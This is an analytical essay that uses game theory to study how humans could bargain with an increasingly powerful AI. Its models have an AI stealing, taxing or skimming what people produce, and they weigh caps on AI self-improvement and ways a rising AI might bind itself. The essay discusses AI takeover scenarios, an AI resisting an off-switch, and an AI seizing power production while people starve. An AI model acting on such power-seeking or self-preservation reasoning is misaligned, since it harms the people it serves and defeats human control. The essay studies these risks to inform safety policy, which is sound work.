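Suppose people make 10 units of zinc each round. If the AI steals, it gets 10 now and 2 in each later round. If it skims, it gets 6 every round. With a discount factor of δ, skimming is worth 6/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5. With δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing 28. With δ = 0.3, skimming is worth 8.6 and stealing 10.9, so the AI steals.

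The weak point in Thompson's argument is that it assumes that the skim is 6 and that people lose less by staying than by fleeing. If the AI can choose how much to take, it has no reason to stop at 6 when people would put up with 7.

Suppose people who fled would keep 3 of their 10 units, with 5 going to the rival and 2 to the local AI. They will stay as long as they keep at least 3, so the local AI can take 7. The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the refuge.

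| Units people would keep after fleeing | Most the AI can skim | Lowest δ at which it skims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 2 | never skims |

When leaving for a refuge is a binding outside option, the outside option principle implies that people get what the refuge is worth, or slightly more, and nothing extra for being useful to the AI they stay with. Any loss from moving lowers this amount. If people would lose 10 units once by moving and have a discount factor of 0.9, that is equivalent to losing 1 unit in every round, so a refuge worth 3 units per round protects them only up to 2.

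A better refuge also makes the AI more likely to steal. If people will not tolerate a skim of more than 2, the AI does better to take all 10 once and let them go. People are still better off with the refuge. With δ = 0.9, losing everything in one round and then keeping 8 in each later round is worth 72 to them, compared with 30 for keeping 3 in every round.

The value of exit therefore depends on why the rival takes less. Thompson suggests that it may have little use for zinc, be more benevolent, or have a comparative advantage in stealing. If the rival is just like the local AI and cannot make a binding promise about how much it will take, it could take as much as it liked once people had moved, and they would be no better off. If both AIs could make binding promises, they would undercut each other to attract workers, and people might keep most of what they made. Thompson also acknowledges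 that the AIs might collude. Exit is worth nothing if people have neither a rival AI nor a refuge to go to.

### A single AI that taxes

In the third case, there is one AI and people have nowhere to flee. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler who expects to stay in power has an interest in his subjects' prosperity. If the AI takes everything, people have little reason to make more zinc, and output falls. If it takes only part, they keep producing. People no longer have any move to make, but the condition is the same as before. With payoffs of 10 for stealing, 6 for taxing and 2 after a theft, the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.5.

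Thompson again assumes the amount the AI takes. How much a tax-collecting AI would leave people depends on how they respond to the tax. If they work just as hard as long as they keep at least 2 units of every 10, the AI will take 8. If they make only 10 × (1 − *t*) units when the tax rate is *t*, the AI collects 10*t*(1 − *t*), which is highest at a rate of one half. People then make 5 units and keep 2.5. Their willingness to work less protects them in the second example, but people who have to work to eat cannot cut back much.

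Thompson accepts that an AI in this position might amount to a slave-owner, but argues that even a slave-owner has reason to keep its workers productive. He also suggests that the AI might limit how much it takes, for example with a fixed tax schedule, because people who trust the limit will produce more. However, the AI might not keep to the limit.

The argument also works only if the AI is patient. Thompson thinks a superintelligent AI would probably be patient, since software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But patience also depends on how fast the AI can grow what it takes. If it can invest stolen zinc and double it every year, a unit next year is worth only half a unit now, so its yearly discount factor is 0.5. If it can triple the zinc, the factor is 0.33, and in the example it would steal. An AI that expects a newer system to replace it soon would also put little weight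 on the future.

Some researchers, including Joe Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley, have suggested that AIs that care only about the short term would be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that training AIs to be short-sighted could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that has power will use it to take everything at once. The two arguments are compatible, because short horizons are supposed to stop an AI from trying to become dominant, while Thompson's warning concerns an AI that already is. The warning matters if a short-sighted AI could gain power without seeking it, for instance if people handed over control of their factories.

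### Refusing to produce until paid

In the last case the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no interest in next year's output. This could happen if many AIs each had a weak claim on the same people. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

People first choose whether to make a lot of zinc or only enough for themselves. If they make a lot, the AI will steal it. If they make only enough for themselves, there is almost nothing to steal, and the AI can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. Suppose the purchased zinc is worth 5 to the AI when it arrives, ignoring people is worth 3, and stealing their small stock is worth 1. If the AI discounts the later delivery by a factor δ, it pays in advance when 5δ is at least 3, which means δ is at least 0.6. A less patient AI ignores them, and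 they live on what they make for themselves.

The AI can safely pay for zinc first because it is strong enough to punish people who don't deliver. People also don't need a union or any other agreement to refuse to make zinc, because nobody gains by making zinc that the AI will steal.

Thompson takes the price as given, but a union would help raise it. If millions of people would each accept slightly more than bare subsistence, the AI can turn down anyone who asks for more and hire someone else. If they bargained together, their refusal to work, as in a strike, would be an inside option. Suppose people and the AI could make 1 unit a round together. During a strike, people live on 0.1 and the AI makes 0.7 without them. Two equally patient sides would settle on 0.1 + ½(1 − 0.1 − 0.7) = 0.2 for the people. If the AI could make 0.89 alone, the people would get 0.105.

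A patient AI is more willing to pay for zinc that arrives later, but it can also wait out a strike. If people lose value from delay nine times as fast as the AI does, they get a tenth of the gain from cooperation, and their share in the first example falls from 0.2 to 0.12.

One problem with this case is that a dominant AI could pay in gold or machinery, collect the zinc and then seize the payment. This can't happen in Thompson's game, which ends when the trade is complete. People would be safer asking for something they could use up at once, such as food, or something nobody can take back, such as the formula for a vaccine.

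The other problem is that the AI could make the strike more painful. Thompson assumes that raiding people who have almost nothing is not worth the AI's energy. That is reasonable if the AI wants only their zinc, but raids can also be a bargaining tactic, as in Slantchev's model. If the AI could cut what people live on from 0.1 to 0.02 without losing anything itself, their share in the example would fall from 0.2 to 0.16. It could also threaten to hurt people unless they worked. The model leaves this out because the AI in it can take what people have made but cannot force them to make more.

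### The case for trade

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful than these cases suggest, because they think trade could make both sides far richer than a fight would. In their starting scenario, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

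Courts can enforce small contracts between humans and an AI, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. They couldn't enforce a peace treaty, because nobody would be left to sue if either side broke it. In one example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking. Peaceful trade is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack.

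The calculation ignores discounting, as they acknowledge. Exchanges that go on forever are worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next. This reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. With one exchange a day, a payoff a year away must keep about 80% of its value. Both sides must also expect the trade to have no known end. If they knew which exchange would be the last, each would gain by attacking at that point, so each would want to strike just before the other did. By the same reasoning, neither would have a reason to wait even at the start.

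Their main argument is about AIs of moderate power, which could hurt humans but would run some risk in trying. It applies only in part to a dominant AI, which does not need people to grant it contract rights and which no court could force to pay its debts, so only the value of future trade holds it back.

Salib and Goldstein support their argument with evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who were given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. Studies of wars find that countries with close economic ties fight each other less often. This is good evidence about groups that would lose a lot by fighting, but a dominant AI would lose little.

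Two other cases in their article fit a dominant AI better. They argue that traders need legal protection against force, citing Edward I's expulsion of the Jews from England when loans came due and Portuguese inquisitors' threats to extort money from rich Jewish merchants. In both cases the weaker side was economically useful, but the stronger side found it easier to take its wealth than to keep dealing with it.

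### Would the AI want anything that people make?

In each of Thompson's cases, the AI wants something that humans produce. A superintelligent AI could presumably make zinc better than any person, so Thompson needs a reason for it to leave that work to humans. Like Salib and Goldstein, he relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to others.

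Salib and Goldstein explain this with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. She still hires the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers, so it could use more of its computing power to find them.

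Salib and Goldstein admit that whether the AI would hire people depends on what it is short of. Suppose a repair takes a person an hour, and keeping the person alive and working for that hour uses 10 kilowatt-hours of energy. A robot could do the job with 1 kilowatt-hour and two hours on an AI chip. If an hour on a chip is worth 5 and a kilowatt-hour is worth 0.1, the person costs 1 and the robot costs 10.1, so the AI hires the person. If an hour on a chip is worth 0.1 and a kilowatt-hour is worth 5, the person costs 50 and the robot costs 5.2. The AI might still pay a person up to 5.2 for the repair, but that would buy only about a tenth of the energy the person needs. In this situation, Salib and Goldstein expect the AI to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark".

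In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would have no lasting use for people as workers or trading partners, because it could build machines that did any job with fewer resources than it takes to keep a person alive.

The amount of energy people need partly supports this reply. Suppose a person needs 100 watts of food energy, crops turn 0.5% of sunlight into food, and solar panels turn 20% of it into electricity. The land that feeds one person could instead supply 4 kilowatts of electricity, enough to run about four large AI chips. To be worth feeding, a person would have to do work worth more to the AI than four chips running day and night. A maintenance worker might do that while robots were clumsy, but it is hard to see how most people could once robots were good.

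Salib and Goldstein reply that a more powerful AI would probably also remove shortages. It might build fusion reactors, for instance, making energy abundant and leaving chips as the only scarce input. People don't need chips to live, so the AI could then employ them without giving up much that it valued. This is possible, but land or raw materials could become scarce instead, and people need those too. The AI would also need enough work that people could do, and it might need only a million technicians out of eight billion people.

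An AI might also trade for resources that people own, if it can use them better than people can and a fight would destroy some of the resources. But Salib and Goldstein note that this reason for peace lasts only until the AI has acquired the resources, and that peace then depends on human labour being worth something to it.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the numbers in Thompson's last three cases no longer hold. A theft would cost the AI no future income, a rival would have no reason to take people in, and nobody would pay in advance for their zinc. Humans could then claim only as much as the AI would lose by fighting them, which was 0.03 of the pie in the first example and would be less if the AI could win with smaller losses.

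## Would a bargain hold as the stronger side grows stronger?

In the last two sections, each side's chance of winning a fight stayed the same from round to round. A deal backed by the threat to fight or leave lasts only as long as the threat does. If one side expects to grow stronger, the other can foresee that the growing side will reopen the deal, and may do better to fight or leave while it still can.

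### Five against 1.45

Suppose two sides divide 1 unit each round and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole flow is worth 10 today. One side is about to lose power. It would win a fight now with probability 0.55, and fighting would make each side lose 0.05 a round from then on. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 a round to the declining side and 0.4 to the rising side, or 5 and 4 in all. Since a fight wastes 1 of the 10, both would prefer a deal that gave the declining side 0.55 every round, which would be worth 5.5 to it and 4.5 to the rising side.

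From the next round on, however, the declining side will have no chance of winning. The rising side could then get 0.95 a round by fighting, so it will leave the other at most 0.05. It can promise 0.55 a round today, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. The most it can credibly offer is everything in this round and 0.05 in each later round, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. The declining side can get 5 by fighting, so it fights. Both sides end up worse off than under the deal at 0.55, even though neither has misjudged anything.

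This is a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the general condition. Bargaining breaks down if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows in one round by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total minus what each side could secure by fighting now. In the example, the surplus is 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. The rising side can secure 4 now and 9.5 a round later, which is worth 8.55 today, so the shift is 4.55. This exceeds the surplus, so bargaining breaks down.

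Powell shows that the same mechanism explains surprise attacks. If striking first gives an advantage, a side that holds back hands that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. He also argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are commitment problems. Two princes who both want a throne could avoid the losses of war by drawing lots, with the odds set to match their chances of winning a war. They fight because the loser of the draw would not accept the result.

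If wars happen because each side lacks information about the other, the risk of war should fall as they learn more. Powell thinks this is a strange account of 1939. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became surer of his aims and readier to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's designs on the East that he could not "see any way of accommodating him".

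Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this theory explains how wars start but not how they end. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended short of total military victory. If the loser can grow strong again, the problem that caused the war remains, and the theory doesn't explain why the two sides would make peace. In their own model, fighting destroys so much that neither side would gain enough from more of it to break the peace. They conclude that large, rapid shifts in power are necessary for this kind of war but not sufficient. The figure of 5 also depends on the fight settling matters for good. If the rising side could lose and start growing again, winning, and therefore fighting now, would be worth less to the declining side.

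### What a slower shift changes

Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.55 to 0.40 and stays there. The rising side could then get 0.55 a round by force, so it can credibly promise the declining side at most 0.45. A deal today is therefore worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05 to the declining side, slightly more than fighting. If the chance fell to 0.39 instead, the best deal would be worth 4.96 and the declining side would fight.

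The declining side's chance of winning can fall to zero without a fight if it falls slowly enough. Suppose it drops by 0.05 a round and the rising side pays only what it must to prevent a fight. In the first round, fighting is worth 0.50 a round to the declining side. Waiting makes its fighting position worse by 0.05 in every later round, a loss worth 0.45 today. The rising side therefore has to pay it 0.95 in that round. The payment then falls by 0.05 each round, reaching 0.50 in the tenth, and stops after that. Together the payments are worth exactly 5 in the first round, the same as fighting then.

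A slower shift in power removes the motive to fight because the rising side can compensate the other for each step. The declining side still has nothing after the tenth round. A ruler who expects to die before then may accept this, but people who care about their grandchildren would not.

### Giving way a slice at a time

In the example, power shifts regardless of what the two sides agree. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied deals that themselves shift power, because holding more of what is being divided makes a side stronger. In his model, two states share some territory. In each round one of them takes as much as it likes, and the other either accepts this or goes to war. In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning a war equals the share of territory it held in the previous round.

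Suppose territory brings military power, each state starts with half of it, and the discount factor is 0.9. A war would cost the defender 1, which is what the whole territory yields in a round. If the attacker takes 0.01 in every round, the defender never fights, because giving up 0.01 for good costs it 0.1, and putting off the war for one round saves a tenth of the war's cost, which is also 0.1. The same holds in every later round, so after fifty rounds the defender has nothing left. If territory gave no military advantage, the attacker could take 0.1 at once, but nothing after that. The defender therefore accepts only smaller demands when land brings power, but it loses far more in the end.

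How much land the defender loses depends on how much extra land improves the other side's chance of winning a war. Suppose the chance of winning changes only half as fast as the share of territory, so that a state with 0.3 of the land wins four times in ten. The defender then stops losing land when it is down to 0.3, because a war would be worth as much to it as what it still holds. If land near an even division changes the odds of winning more than in proportion, an initially weaker state loses everything or nearly everything. Fearon finds much the same pattern under any rules that let either side fight in any round, as long as territory keeps moving in one direction.

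War becomes possible if a small concession would greatly increase the other side's power. Suppose the attacker holds 0.4 of the land and would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. War is worth 0.5 a round to the attacker, so it wants more than it has. But the only land the defender can give up lies across a river, and with a foothold there the attacker would win with probability 0.9. The defender can get 3 in total by fighting now. If it gives up the land, it keeps less than 0.6 in this round and at most 0.2 in each later round, which is worth less than 2.4 in total, so it fights. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as land of this kind.

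### Should a weaker party pay for a way out?

A party that fears a worse deal later can try to improve its alternatives. By the outside option principle, a party as patient as its opponent gains nothing by raising its outside option from 0.2 to 0.4 of the surplus, but gains 0.2 by raising it from 0.6 to 0.8. A party that starts at 0.2 therefore benefits only if it gets far enough past one half to recover what it spent. Spending on an inside option, such as a strike fund, improves its share from the first pound.

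The threshold is lower for a party in a poor position. Someone who would otherwise get 0.03 gains from any refuge worth more than that. A refuge that has no effect today can also matter later. Take the example in which the declining side gets 5 from fighting now and 1.45 from a deal. If it had a refuge worth 0.45 a round that the rising side could never take, the rising side would have to leave it at least that much in later rounds. A deal could then be worth 5.05 to the declining side, which would have no reason to fight now. Here the rising side gains from its opponent's refuge too.

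Investing in an outside option is often pure waste for the two sides together. Morita and Servátka (2018), in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*, describe a publisher that keeps its own printing presses on standby to get better terms from a printer. In their experiment, a buyer and a seller had 100 to divide. The seller could first pay 10 for an outside option worth 25, 35 or 65, and the buyer then made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If both are selfish, the seller should always invest, because the buyer has to match the option's value. With an option of 65, the seller should end up with 55 and the buyer with 35, so 10 of the original 100 is lost.

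In Morita and Servátka's experiment, buyers offered sellers more than their outside option, but the extra amount shrank as the option grew. Buyers also rewarded sellers who had not invested in an outside option, and paid them more for passing up an option worth 65 than one worth 25 or 35. To see whether buyers resented the investment, Morita and Servátka ran another version in which a computer decided whether the seller had the option. The extra amount still shrank, so much of the effect came from the changed bargaining position. Buyers seemed to hold the investment against the seller only when the option was worth 65. If the stronger side has some goodwill toward the weaker party, the weaker party may therefore lose part of it by building a strong outside option.

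### Why the other side wants to close it

When a binding outside option raises one party's share, the other party loses the same amount. Suppose two parties would otherwise split one pound equally. If one can leave for 0.8, the other keeps only 0.2, so it would pay up to 0.3 to close that exit and get its 0.5 back. It would gain nothing by closing an exit worth 0.4, which is less than the holder's equal share. A stronger party therefore tries to buy up, block or forbid the exits that raise the weaker party's share, and can safely tolerate the rest.

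Both sides can also gain when one pays the other not to invest in an outside option. In the experiment, a buyer who paid the seller 60 not to invest in an option worth 65 would keep 40 instead of 35, and the seller would end up with 60 instead of 55. But the seller has to receive the money before giving up the chance to invest, because afterwards a selfish buyer would offer nothing.

A party that expects to lose its exit may use it early. Suppose it can leave now for good and get 0.8 a round, worth 8 in all, but the other side will close the exit next round and then give it 0.5 a round. Even if it got the full 1 this round, staying would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so it leaves. The other side then gets nothing, though it could have kept 0.2 a round by making a believable promise to leave the exit open. The other side gains from closing the exit only if it can do so without warning.

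### Deals with an AI whose power is growing

Goldstein argues that shifting power makes deals between humans and AI hard to trust. He sees humans as the declining side because he expects AI systems to become more capable as companies train them on more data with more computing power. Some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up progress by improving other AI systems. Humans would expect an AI to reopen any deal once it could, so they might attack it first. The AI might foresee this and attack before they did.

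Goldstein also points out that some of the things humans and AIs would bargain over are sources of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and one that wins the right to improve itself becomes stronger. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power. Fearon's result suggests that his view is too strong, because small enough steps need not cause a fight. The greater danger may be that humans accept each step until they have little left to bargain with.

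Goldstein's argument depends on how fast the odds of winning a war would change, but he does not estimate that rate. He cites trends in the accuracy of language models, and says that nobody can convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. The shift in power in each round of bargaining also depends on how long humans take to respond. If a government needs a year to agree on terms, one round's shift reflects a year of progress.

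He proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out recursive self-improvement by restricting the use of AI to improve AI. In the example, a cap that kept the declining side's chance of winning at 0.40 would be enough for a peaceful deal. The rising side would benefit too, getting about 4.95 from such a deal compared with 4 from a fight.

One objection is that humans would have to check that the cap was holding, and Goldstein himself stresses that AI capabilities are hard to measure. If abilities can appear suddenly, a limit on computing power might not prevent a jump. Checking would also reduce the payoff from a deal in every round. With a cap that froze the odds at 0.55, the declining side could get at most 0.6 a round in a deal and 0.5 by fighting, so it would rather fight than give up more than 0.1 a round for checks. Powell describes a similar cause of war, in which a state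 attacks because deterring its enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

A cap also gives up whatever the growth would have produced. If growth would make the pie ten times larger, an AI with a 45% chance of winning a fight and then removing the cap would rather fight than accept half of today's pie. Humans might want the growth too. Companies and governments would also have to trust one another to observe the cap, which is a commitment problem among humans. But nobody needs an AI's consent to a cap while the AI is too weak to resist, so a cap is much easier to impose early.

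### How a strong party might bind itself

The rising side in these examples would gain if it could make a promise it could not later break. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why it does not give up some of its future strength. He proves that in a two-round model where the sides can bargain over military resources as well as territory, they never fight, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state can give up weapons now, so the other side does not have to trust it later.

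States have agreed to limit their own power. The United States was on course to overtake the British navy after the First World War, and under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the signatories limited their fleets. Carrying out the treaty meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux adds that arms agreements in the 1930s either never materialized or failed to stop Germany's rise, so after 1945 European governments tried to control the sources of military power instead. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which could impose fines but could not enforce them by force. It helped security mainly because any country preparing for war would be found out early.

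Chadefaux also explains when this fails. A state cannot hand over its experience or knowledge, or half of its first nuclear weapon. He thinks knowledge is less of a problem than it looks, because it wins wars only together with material resources, and a state can give up more of those. An AI could likewise leave the chips and power stations it runs on under human control. That would reassure people only if the AI could not copy itself to other machines or take the hardware back.

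Impatience is another obstacle. In the deal with a 0.40 cap, the rising side takes nothing in the first round and 0.55 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.5, those later shares are worth 0.55 to it today, while fighting at once for 0.40 a round is worth 0.8, so it refuses the deal. Chadefaux finds that war can return in this way when the two sides want to enjoy the same things that bring power and the rising side cares less about the future than the declining one. An AI that could quickly multiply whatever it seized would be impatient in this sense.

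A strong party can also share its power. Chadefaux cites research on rulers who gave weaker groups a say in later decisions by accepting parliaments or extending the vote. Goldstein suggests bringing AIs into democratic institutions, partly because democracies rarely fight one another. Joining these institutions could give a rising AI less reason to fight, but they would bind a dominant AI only if they could still stop it.

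In principle, software might be able to make promises that a government cannot, by changing its own code so that it could not break them. To trust such a promise, the other side would have to be able to read the code and be sure that no unaltered copy existed. Goldstein notes that people have little insight into how current AI systems reach their goals, so for now they could not check one.

All of these methods have to be in place before the shift in power is complete. In the example, the rising side would give up a lot to bind itself today, because the other side can still fight for 5. One round later, the other side could get nothing by fighting. The rising side would then have no reason to limit itself unless it wanted something that people would produce only if they trusted it. The AI in Thompson's model promises to keep its taxes low for this reason.
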